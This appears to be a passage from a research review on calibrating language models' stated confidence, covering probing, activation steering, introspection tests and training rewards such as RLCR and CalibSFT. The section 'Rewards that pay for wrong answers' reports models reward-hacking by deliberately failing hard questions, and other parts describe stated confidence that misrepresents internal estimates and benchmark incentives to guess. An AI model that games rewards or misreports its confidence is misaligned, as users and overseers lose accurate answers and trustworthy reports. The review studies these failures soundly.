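Good calibration scores don't refute the argument, because imitated confidence can look well calibrated wherever models and people find the same questions hard.

Vandeventer and colleagues have an interest in this conclusion, since their company builds the alternative they recommend. Their argument is weakest where it infers what the network computes from what training rewards. A model trained only to predict text might still form an estimate of its own accuracy as a by-product, and that estimate might influence the confidence it states. Whether this happens is an empirical question.

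### Probes and steering

A language model passes each token through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for the token, called its activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the list has 3,584 numbers. A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each number by its own fixed weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights using questions whose outcome they know, such as whether the model answered correctly, and then test the probe on other questions. If it predicts those outcomes well, the activations contain information about accuracy.

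A probe's weights also define a direction, a particular way of changing all the activations at once. In activation steering, researchers add a multiple of some direction to the activations while the model runs and check whether its output changes. Steering is a stronger test than probing of what affects the model's output, because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses.

### Accuracy and stated confidence in different directions

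In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) applied both methods to Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran each question 50 times and fitted a probe to predict the share of right answers, using activations from a prompt that did not mention confidence. In Qwen, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. They fitted a second probe to predict the confidence the model stated when asked only for a rating.

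Miao and Ungar compared the two directions by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine stayed below 0.04 at every layer. They conclude that the models contain well-calibrated information about their accuracy but fail to express it.

A cosine of 0.04 is close to chance, since two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.017 in size (1/√3,584). But quantities represented along perpendicular directions can still be correlated. The axes on a chart of people's heights and weights are perpendicular, yet taller people tend to be heavier. So the small cosine doesn't by itself prove that stated confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

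The result also depends on how one finds the directions. Miao and Ungar tried another method, subtracting the average activations for low-confidence cases from those for high-confidence ones, and doing the same for accuracy. The cosine between the two directions then reached +0.26 when they asked the model only for a confidence rating, but fell to −0.63 when they asked it to rate its confidence and solve the problem. They attribute this to interference from reasoning, but they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

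Steering along the confidence direction moved Mistral's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 65% to anywhere between 23% and 99%. Miao and Ungar used this steering to correct the models' stated confidence. For each new question, they took the accuracy probe's output as the target and used a curve fitted in advance to choose the amount of steering that would make the model state that figure on average. The ECE on mathematics fell from 14.9% to 3.7% for Llama, from 35.1% to 3.3% for Mistral, and from 36.0% to 10.7% for Qwen.

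This improvement comes from the probe. Once the probe has estimated 40%, steering only makes the model say 40%, and a program could print the number instead. The probe had also learned from marked answers, unlike the unsteered model. The experiment shows that the model contains useful information, but the researchers had to connect it to the stated number.

A model's stated confidence can differ from the confidence measured from its internal states. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* fitted a probe to a forecasting model's internal states and got an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. Forecasts stated at 93% came true 70% of the time, and those stated at 75% came true 44% of the time. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence that 30 models expressed in words with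 internal signals on ten tasks, and found that the two matched only weakly on individual questions.

### When a model forms its confidence

A model might come up with a confidence rating only when someone asks for one. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. Each token's activations can depend only on the text up to that token, so the activations at the line break could not reflect the request.

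Steering at the line break just after the answer changed the model's stated confidence, while steering at the next token did not. When the researchers copied the line break's activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. In a test with a short prompt, stopping the final token from drawing on the line break changed about 21% of the confidence ratings. Stopping it from drawing directly on the question and answer changed only about 10%, no more than a control did. The model had apparently formed a confidence estimate at the line break and retrieved it later.

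Token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues take this as a sign of sophisticated self-evaluation that goes beyond how readily the answer came. But these percentages only measure how well each signal predicts stated confidence. Stated confidence was itself slightly worse than average token probability at predicting whether an answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75.

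A model that imitates human confidence could also form its estimate early, by representing just after the answer that people usually sound sure about facts of this kind. The experiments are strong evidence that the model doesn't make up its confidence number when asked, but they don't rule out imitation.

### Components that inflate confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a network that raise confidence in wrong answers. They had two 3-billion-parameter models answer questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced each wrong answer with the correct one and kept the cases where this sharply lowered the model's preference for high ratings. They measured this preference as the model's average raw score for ratings of 70 or more, minus its average for ratings of 30 or less.

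Comparing the two versions revealed a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, that was largely the same across three question sets. Cutting 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections in each model removed 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings.

A control on Qwen2.5-3B suggests that these components do not detect errors. In one example, the model was asked for Henry Feilden's occupation and answered "architect". The table gives the average effect of each kind of replacement.

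| Replacement | Example | Change in preference for high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated wrong answer | board game | −8.68 |

Every replacement had about the same effect, so the components seem to favour the answer the model gave, whether or not it is right. However, the researchers had excluded the cases where the correct answer raised confidence. When they analysed those separately, the ten most important components were all different, so correctness may affect the models' confidence by another route.

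Steering the inflating components cut Llama's ECE on one question set from 0.570 to 0.020. A milder setting left the ECE at 0.063 but gave a better Brier score (0.146 against 0.161), which suggests the stronger setting also removed useful differences in confidence between answers. Zhao and colleagues also tried Platt scaling, a standard formula that adjusts stated confidences using two constants fitted to marked answers. It gave a lower ECE than the best steering in all four comparisons, so the average error can be corrected without looking inside the model, although finding the source of overconfidence helps explain it.

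### Whose accuracy a probe measures

A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly may only be detecting that some questions are hard for everyone. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. It predicted whether each model would answer correctly, using either that model's own activations or those of another model given the same question. Across all questions, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage over the other model's.

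This comparison favours the outside model, because any two models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so one model's success is a good predictor of another's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions on which the models differed. A model's own activations were about 5% better predictors on the factual questions in this group, but no better on the mathematical ones. Part of the signal on factual questions is therefore specific to the model, perhaps because it reflects whether the model can retrieve the fact. This agrees with the small advantage that Kadavath and colleagues found when models predicted their own results.

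Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found no such advantage. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from a question alone, whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. But Llama answers about 78% of these questions correctly, so always predicting success would do about as well. These two accuracies are therefore unlikely to reveal an advantage of the size that Ashuach and colleagues found.

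Probes can also fail on new subjects. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which refine many words of an answer at once instead of writing them in order. A probe fitted on school mathematics gave a gain of 0.021 on science questions, which was within the margin of error. Refitting the probe on those questions raised the gain to 0.105. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) found that probes did not consistently outperform ordinary confidence measures in six diffusion models that write code.

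### Whether models act on their confidence

A model's stated confidence helps predict whether it will choose to answer a question, which suggests that it is more than a manner of speaking. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including GPT-4o, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and later asked the same questions with an extra option to abstain. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second, even after the researchers controlled for each question's difficulty. Adding stated confidence to token probabilities improved the prediction, although stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

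This is good evidence that the stated number and the decision to abstain share some internal basis. It doesn't show that the basis is an estimate of accuracy, since a question that sounds obscure could make a model both hedge and abstain.

The researchers also steered Gemma 3 27B towards higher confidence, and it abstained less. But they had found the steering direction by contrasting cases where the best answer was much more probable than abstaining with cases where it was only slightly more probable, so steering along it should reduce abstention almost by construction.

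*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes a case in which a probe could detect that a model was working from corrupted input, but the model's stated confidence mostly reflected whether the final output looked plausible.

### Asking models about their own states

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes that a model introspects only if it can report on its own state better than another model can when given the same prompt and output. Otherwise the report could be an inference that any reader might make.

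In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight open models in some runs, left them unchanged in control runs, and asked each model whether its computation had changed. The models' pooled answers distinguished altered runs from control runs no better than chance (AUROC 0.5007). Yet a probe on the same activations distinguished them with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral 7B. After training on examples of such changes, a version of Qwen answered correctly in all 200 test trials, which used alterations it had not seen before. The original models had the information and could have learned to report it, but they had not been trained to do so.

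The pooled figure is less general than it looks, because it comes from only two of the models (11,216 pairs of runs) and Qwen, which supplied two thirds of the pairs, almost always answered that nothing had changed. Answering that way guarantees a score near 0.5. Qwen's confidence in that answer tended to be lower when something had changed (AUROC 0.647), so its confidence rating reflected some information about the change that its answer did not.

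An artificial change to a model's activations is also a poor substitute for ordinary uncertainty. Models learn from text in which people often say how sure they are but never describe having their activations edited by a researcher, so a model could fail Ferrara's test and still express uncertainty fairly well.

Two tests of whether models can explain or predict their own behaviour gave conflicting results, and neither measured confidence. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two models learned to predict their own behaviour no better than each other's. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer helped predict its behaviour more than an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer. The advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which have no hidden reasoning to draw on.

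### Hesitant wording in reasoning models

Reasoning models often write phrases such as "wait" or "maybe I should check", which readers may take as signs of doubt. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared how decisive the wording was with three estimates of the model's internal confidence. The first combined token probabilities with the model's hidden states, the second used token probabilities alone, and the third measured how often the model repeated a step when rerun from the same point. Another model scored the wording for decisiveness, and its scores agreed well with human ratings.

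The clearest result comes from two ordinary chat models and versions of them trained on long reasoning texts generated by DeepSeek-R1. The table shows averages for graduate-level science questions on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Decisive wording | Hidden-state estimate | Token estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.841 | 0.739 |
| After reasoning training | 0.463 | 0.888 | 0.787 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.959 | 0.911 | 0.909 |
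| After reasoning training | 0.584 | 0.925 | 0.822 |

The models' wording became far more hesitant, while their internal confidence rose or, on one measure for Qwen, fell much less than the confidence they expressed. The imitation argument predicts this, since the models picked up a hesitant style from another model's writing. Telling reasoning models in the prompt that they had good access to their own confidence did not bring their wording and internal confidence closer together.

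The internal estimates are imperfect standards. Token probabilities measure how predictable the text is, and "wait, let me check" may be very predictable even where the model is likely to be wrong. The estimates also disagreed about the same texts. Across whole answers, decisive wording had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the token estimate but only 0.10 with the estimate from repeated runs. Gani and colleagues suggest that models may have no single internal confidence for their words to match.

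### Whether the origin of a confidence matters

One reply to the imitation argument is that nobody needs to know where a confidence estimate comes from if it is reliable on new questions. A doctor can trust a well-tested risk score even though the score involves no introspection. The predictor built by Xiao and colleagues supports this reply. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the marked answers of eight models and used it to estimate how likely a given answer was to be right. On answers from Qwen3-32B, which it had not seen in training, the predictor had an ECE of 0.029, compared with 0.073 for Qwen3-32B's own token-based confidence.

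However, this reply holds only if the predictor works on new questions. When Xiao and colleagues tested their predictor on a new question set, it still ranked answers well, but it needed marked answers from 5% of that set to be as well calibrated as a predictor trained on it. Kadavath and colleagues saw the same pattern when they tested a model trained on trivia on arithmetic. Using a model's internal states doesn't guarantee that a predictor will work on new questions either, as the probe that failed on science questions shows.

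Where a confidence estimate comes from also limits how useful it is. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. Both are right on 70 and both are wrong on 10. On the other 20, each model is right on the 10 that the other gets wrong. A predictor based only on how hard a question is for models in general could at best assign 100%, 0% and 50% to the three groups. It would be perfectly calibrated for both models, but a user couldn't use it to pick out which 10 of a model's 20 disputed answers are right. To do that, the confidence has to depend on something specific to the model that gave the answer.

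## Training models to state calibrated confidence

Training could teach a model to base its stated confidence on its record of right and wrong answers, but only if the training signal depends on that confidence as well as the answer. Ordinary training has no such signal, and several research groups have tried to add one.

### What text prediction rewards

A base model's training penalises it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose a phrase continues with "yes" in a share q of the training text, and the model gives "yes" a probability of p. The average penalty is

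−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

If a model states probability p and the true probability is q, the slope of the expected logarithmic loss with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is zero only when p = q. The logarithmic score is therefore strictly proper, like the Brier score. This helps explain why Kadavath and colleagues found large base models well calibrated on lettered options, where the next token is the answer. But when a model states its confidence in words, the same rule rewards it only for imitating how people write.

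Calibrated predictions don't prevent false answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that base models must make errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model can assign sensible probabilities to many dates, but it still has to write one of them, and that date may be wrong.

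Post-training can damage the calibration that a model learns from text prediction. The best-known example is from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The base model's probabilities for multiple-choice answers closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after post-training. These were token probabilities, so they don't show how post-training affected the model's stated confidence.

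### Rewards for right answers alone

Many reasoning models go through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each question several times and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose option A has a 60% chance of being right and option B has a 40% chance. A model that picks A in 60% of its attempts and B in the rest gets an average reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while one that always picks A gets 0.60. Training therefore pushes the token probability of A towards 100%, even though A is right only 60% of the time.

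*SanSi* (2026) describes this problem in a model that gives a probability to each option, and corrects it by subtracting the probability of the chosen option from the reward. Suppose A is correct 60% of the time and B 40%. If the model gives A 90%, the average reward is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 for picking A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for picking B. Training then shifts probability to B until the model gives A 60% and B 40%, where both choices have an average reward of zero. In each of three training runs, this reward gave a lower ECE than ordinary supervised training (0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, against 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079), with accuracy within a point.

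A 1-or-0 reward has no effect on stated confidence, because a right answer earns 1 whether the model says it is 10% or 100% sure. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a reward does nothing to discourage confident errors. The reward doesn't create overconfidence by itself, but it leaves a model's existing habits unchanged, and many models already state high confidence.

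Marking that gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know" also rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. A random date has an expected score of about 1/365, which is better than the zero for "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so developers who optimise for them encourage models to guess when unsure. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One responds "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 10 more right and 30 wrong, and scores 70. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their marking, because adding a few separate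 tests for hallucination would leave the incentive to guess in place.

Under one such scheme, a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold the examiner announces. If the model has a chance p of being right, answering earns

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points and a guess pays only above 75% confidence. With t at 0.5, the guessing model in the example scores 40 and the honest one still scores 60. This is an argument about incentives, and it doesn't measure how much of models' overconfidence comes from benchmarks.

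### Adding confidence to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put the stated confidence into the reward. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). It has five steps:

1. The model reasons about a question and gives an answer.
2. It writes an analysis of its uncertainty and states a confidence, q, between 0 and 1.
3. A program marks the answer, with y = 1 if it is right and y = 0 if it is wrong.
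4. The attempt earns y − (q − y)², which is correctness minus the squared error of the confidence.
5. Training makes attempts that earned more than the average for that question more likely.

The table shows the rewards for a model that is right 60% of the time.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |
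| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². For any given answer, this is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its actual chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a perfect calibration score but no reward.

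Averaging the threshold marking scheme over many thresholds can give rewards like RLCR's, as *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves. Stating 60% confidence then amounts to answering at every threshold below 60% and abstaining at every higher one. If each threshold t has weight 2(1 − t), the average reward is 0.84 for a right answer and −0.36 for a wrong one, the same as in RLCR.

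Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on more questions of the same kind and on six new tasks, including trivia, mathematics and graduate-level science.

| | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar: base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
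| Familiar: correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Familiar: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| New: base model | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| New: correctness reward | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| New: RLCR | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

After training with the correctness reward, the Brier score and ECE both equal the error rate and the AUROC is 0.50, as they would for a model that always stated 100% confidence. The training lowered ECE on familiar questions only because accuracy rose towards that confidence. On new tasks, where accuracy hardly changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B, whose ECE fell slightly on mathematics and rose from 0.469 to 0.515 on other subjects.

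Much of RLCR's gain on familiar questions comes from bringing average confidence closer to accuracy. Always stating 62% confidence would have given a Brier score of about 0.24, so most of the improvement from 0.37 to 0.21 was possible without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates the two, also rose from 0.50 to 0.69 and was nearly as high on new tasks. A change in average confidence alone can't explain that.

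The size of that rise in AUROC on new tasks varies. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, the AUROC on new tasks was 0.60. The Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always saying 50%. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, also trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR and tested it on a partly different set of new tasks. The AUROC was 0.54 after training on mathematics and 0.57 after training on the multi-paragraph questions, compared with 0.53 for the base model.

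The reward improves calibration more than the written analysis does. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on familiar questions fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis, which cut the number of tokens it used by more than half.

Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error on new tasks is often still high, and that a model may give high confidence to several contradictory answers. They sampled several answers to the same question, averaged the model's confidence in each distinct answer, and added up the averages. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 100%. The total stayed near 100% on familiar questions but exceeded it on new tasks. RLCR scores each attempt separately, so it doesn't directly penalize a model for answering "Lyon,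 80%" in one attempt and "Marseille, 70%" in another.

In a follow-up paper, *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list several answers in one response, each with its own confidence. When only one answer can be right, a formatting reward keeps the total confidence at or below 100%. They report better calibration for the set of answers as a whole. The limit applies only within a response, so separate responses could still conflict. In medical diagnosis, the model's first answer was also right less often than with ordinary RLCR (43% compared with 55%).

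### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

The balance between correctness and calibration in the reward is easy to get wrong. If the reward is the Brier penalty alone, a model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence receives an average penalty of 0.24, while one that gives an absurd answer with 0% confidence receives no penalty. Tan and colleagues call this "confidence reward hacking" and tested whether it happens in practice.

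If a model honestly reports its probability p of being correct, doubling the Brier penalty in RLCR changes its expected reward to 2p² − p. This is negative when p is below 50%, so the model can get a higher reward by deliberately failing those questions. With a logarithmic penalty instead, the threshold is about 65%. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly after training with each reward on multi-paragraph questions, some of which had paragraphs missing.

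| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

As the theory predicts, the faulty rewards did the most relative damage on hard questions, but the size of the effect varied. The doubled penalty barely changed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems. It reduced accuracy to almost zero on another set, where training with the correctness reward had reached 53% accuracy on the easy problems.

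For some of the lost answers, the model replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence. A user may prefer this to a confident guess, and Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should abstain or give its best guess with low confidence. Either way, a calibration score doesn't measure the loss.

Tan and colleagues also compared rewards that give no incentive to fail but differ in how heavily they penalise overconfidence relative to underconfidence. In most of their tests, heavier relative penalties for overconfidence lowered average confidence relative to accuracy. A developer can therefore change a model's average confidence by adjusting the reward, whether or not the model gets better at recognising its mistakes.

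### Too few values to learn from

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model tries. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from three open models before any such training and found that fewer than 5% had a stated confidence below 50%. They show that the training signal for each value is its probability multiplied by how much better it scores than the model's average.

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly, and states 95% confidence in 98% of its attempts and 40% in the other 2%. The expected Brier penalty is 0.5425 for stating 95% and 0.24 for stating 40%. The push towards 40% is the product of the two frequencies and the difference between the penalties, 0.98 × 0.02 × 0.3025 ≈ 0.006. If the model stated the two values equally often, the push would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3025 ≈ 0.076, about 13 times as strong.

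Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The base model answers each question 50 times. Each answer's target confidence is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average over all 50 is still 60%. Because 61% of the targets were exactly 0% or 100%, Wang and colleagues drew equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learns the confidence for every answer but learns the reasoning only from right ones.

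The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on eight familiar sets of mathematics questions and eight new sets on other subjects.

| | Familiar: ECE | Familiar: AUROC | New: ECE | New: AUROC | New: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 | 0.452 |
| CalibSFT | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 | 0.292 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 | 0.311 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 | 0.232 |

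On familiar mathematics, CalibSFT improved both calibration and discrimination. On new subjects, it cut the ECE almost in half but made the model worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model's average confidence moved closer to its average accuracy, yet its Brier score was still worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%.

Adding RLCR raised the AUROC on new subjects above the untrained model's, so the combination improved discrimination there. RLCR alone had a good AUROC even though AUROC did not rise during RLCR training. The two results may differ because they come from different questions.

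Wang and colleagues also checked whether average confidence falls on harder question sets. Across the eight new sets, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy was 0.51 after RLCR alone and 0.73 when CalibSFT preceded it. The rank correlation rose only from 0.55 to 0.62, so with just eight sets, these results are weak evidence that CalibSFT helps the model judge difficulty.

Random variation in a model's stated confidence worsens its expected Brier score even when the average is right. If a model should state 60% but states 90% half of the time and 30% the other half, its expected score is worse by 0.3² = 0.09. Fan and colleagues avoid this by reserving two tokens, for high and low confidence, instead of having the model write a number. They use the model's relative probability of the two tokens as its confidence and train that probability directly. They report the best accuracy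 and calibration of the methods they compared in mathematics and programming, but the method needs access to token probabilities.

### Level and ranking on new tasks

In RL-ARC, Lee and Lee's method, the model states separate confidences in its reasoning and its answer. The method adds two penalties to RLCR. When the answer is right, the model loses reward for any difference between the two confidences, and when the answer is wrong, it loses reward for confidence in its reasoning.

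Together, these penalties favour understatement. With both weights set to 1, a model that is right 60% of the time would get the highest reward by stating about 48% confidence. Since models tend to be overconfident on new tasks, lowering every stated confidence can reduce calibration error without the model learning anything new. On new tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, the ECE was 0.16, down from 0.20 with RLCR, while the AUROC stayed at 0.54. When Lee and Lee tried each penalty alone, the one for wrong answers gave an ECE of 0.15 and the one for right answers gave 0.21, so the calibration gain came from penalising confidence. With the newer Qwen3-8B, the AUROC also rose, from 0.66 to 0.69, which suggests a small improvement in discrimination.

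*EpiCaR* shows the opposite pattern. A model solves mathematics problems, and a program marks the solutions. The model then trains on its correct solutions. It also learns from all its solutions, right or wrong, to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether each one is correct. Its confidence is the probability of "yes" relative to "no".

On the kind of mathematics used in training, Qwen-3-8B's AUROC rose from 0.727 to 0.797 and its ECE fell from 0.196 to 0.131. On easier school problems, its AUROC also rose, from 0.654 to 0.722, but its ECE got worse, rising from 0.215 to 0.364. The model got 89.5% of these problems right, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.105 of the final ECE. It had become better at recognising its mistakes, but the rest of the ECE must come from underconfidence. *EpiCaR* acknowledges this gap and notes that the training never required the probabilities to match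 accuracy.

The result does not hold for every model and subject. In programming, Llama-3-8B's Brier score improved from 0.391 to 0.246, but its AUROC fell from 0.551 to 0.538. Its average confidence moved closer to its accuracy, but it became slightly worse at giving correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones.

| On new tasks | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR instead of correctness reward, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
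| CalibSFT instead of no training, Qwen3-8B | 0.469 → 0.255 | 0.657 → 0.612 |
| CalibSFT and RLCR instead of no training, Qwen3-8B | 0.469 → 0.182 | 0.657 → 0.713 |
| RL-ARC instead of RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.54 → 0.54 |
| RL-ARC instead of RLCR, Qwen3-8B | 0.22 → 0.17 | 0.66 → 0.69 |
| *EpiCaR* instead of no training, Qwen-3-8B, school mathematics | 0.215 → 0.364 | 0.654 → 0.722 |

The changes in AUROC are better evidence of a trained ability than the changes in ECE. A formula such as Platt scaling can correct average confidence that is too high or too low, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the original confidence scores don't.

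### A failed experiment and its repair

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a preregistered test of supervised training on Gemma 3 4B, a model that stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of right answers set the target confidence for that question, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. The plan kept only the 1,107 questions on which the model's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it false answers.

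The training failed. On new trivia questions, the AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed almost every example with a low target, so the model could do well in training by always stating 95% confidence.

Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, which was not in the plan. The AUROC reached 0.774. A control model trained on the same targets in shuffled order scored 0.501, so the gain came from the match between questions and targets. But the repaired model stated a confidence of either 5% or 95% in nearly all its answers. It was right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% when it stated 95%. These figures imply an ECE of about 0.18. Replacing 5% with 22% and 95% with 77% would remove nearly all of that error on these questions without changing the AUROC.

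So after training, the model's stated confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones, but it did not match how often the answers were right. The training also changed the answers themselves, since accuracy fell again, to 49.7%. Part of the rise in AUROC could therefore come from wrong answers that are easier to recognise. On a broader multiple-choice test, AUROC rose less, from 0.535 to 0.616.

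### Ruling out shortcuts

A model can appear to know what it knows by using shortcuts, such as always saying "yes, I know" or recognising familiar names. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) tried to train self-knowledge while ruling out these shortcuts. They asked the model each question in one session and asked whether it knew the answer in another, so it could not judge an answer it had just written.

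Their method makes many copies of the model with small random changes to its weights, scores each copy, and moves the model towards the changes that scored best. A copy earns 2 points for a right answer with "yes", 1 for a right answer with "no", 1 for a wrong answer with "no", and 0 for a wrong answer with "yes". If a copy's chance of being right is p, saying "yes" earns 2p on average and saying "no" earns 1, so it should say "yes" only when p is above 0.5. A copy never earns more by getting an answer wrong on purpose.

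The main measure, d′, compares how often the model says "yes" on questions it gets right (hits) and on questions it gets wrong (false alarms):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means that "yes" carries no information, however often the model says it. Agreement between self-reports and results doesn't measure this. Gemini 3 Flash's reports agreed with its results 90.7% of the time, but it answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, so always saying "yes" would have matched its results more often.

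In Qwen2.5 1.5B, training raised d′ from 0.20 to 0.93. The figures imply that the hit rate stayed at 58% while false alarms fell from 50% to 23%. The self-reports improved while accuracy hardly changed. Changing only the threshold for saying "yes" would have moved both rates in the same direction, so this is clear evidence of better discrimination, though some of it may come from recognising questions that are hard for most models.

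Park and colleagues also tried a prompt not used in training, which told the model to write "I don't know" if it didn't know. Agreement between abstaining and being wrong rose from 59.9% to 78.1% in the 3-billion-parameter model. This suggests that the ability does not depend on one form of question, although agreement also depends on how often a model abstains.

Park and colleagues also tried to rule out familiarity as a cue. They taught the 1.5-billion-parameter model facts about fictional events, then trained its self-reports only on real trivia. On questions about the fictional events, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which they take as evidence that the self-reports draw on the model's own knowledge.

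The other figures from this test make the result much weaker. The model answered 51.09% of the fictional questions correctly, and its self-reports agreed with its results 48.97% of the time, compared with 48.91% if it had always said "no". A d′ of 0.65 is compatible with these numbers only if the model said "yes" to roughly one question in a thousand, so the estimate depends on very few answers. An AUROC calculated from the probability of "yes" on every fictional question would better test whether the model could tell which of the new facts it had learned.

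## Training models to weigh evidence

A model that has learned to recognise its own mistakes may still change its beliefs too much, or not at all, when shown a new result. Training a model to update correctly is difficult because an answer key shows whether the final answer is right, but not how much the model should have changed its beliefs at each step. One approach is to train the model to copy a program that updates perfectly.

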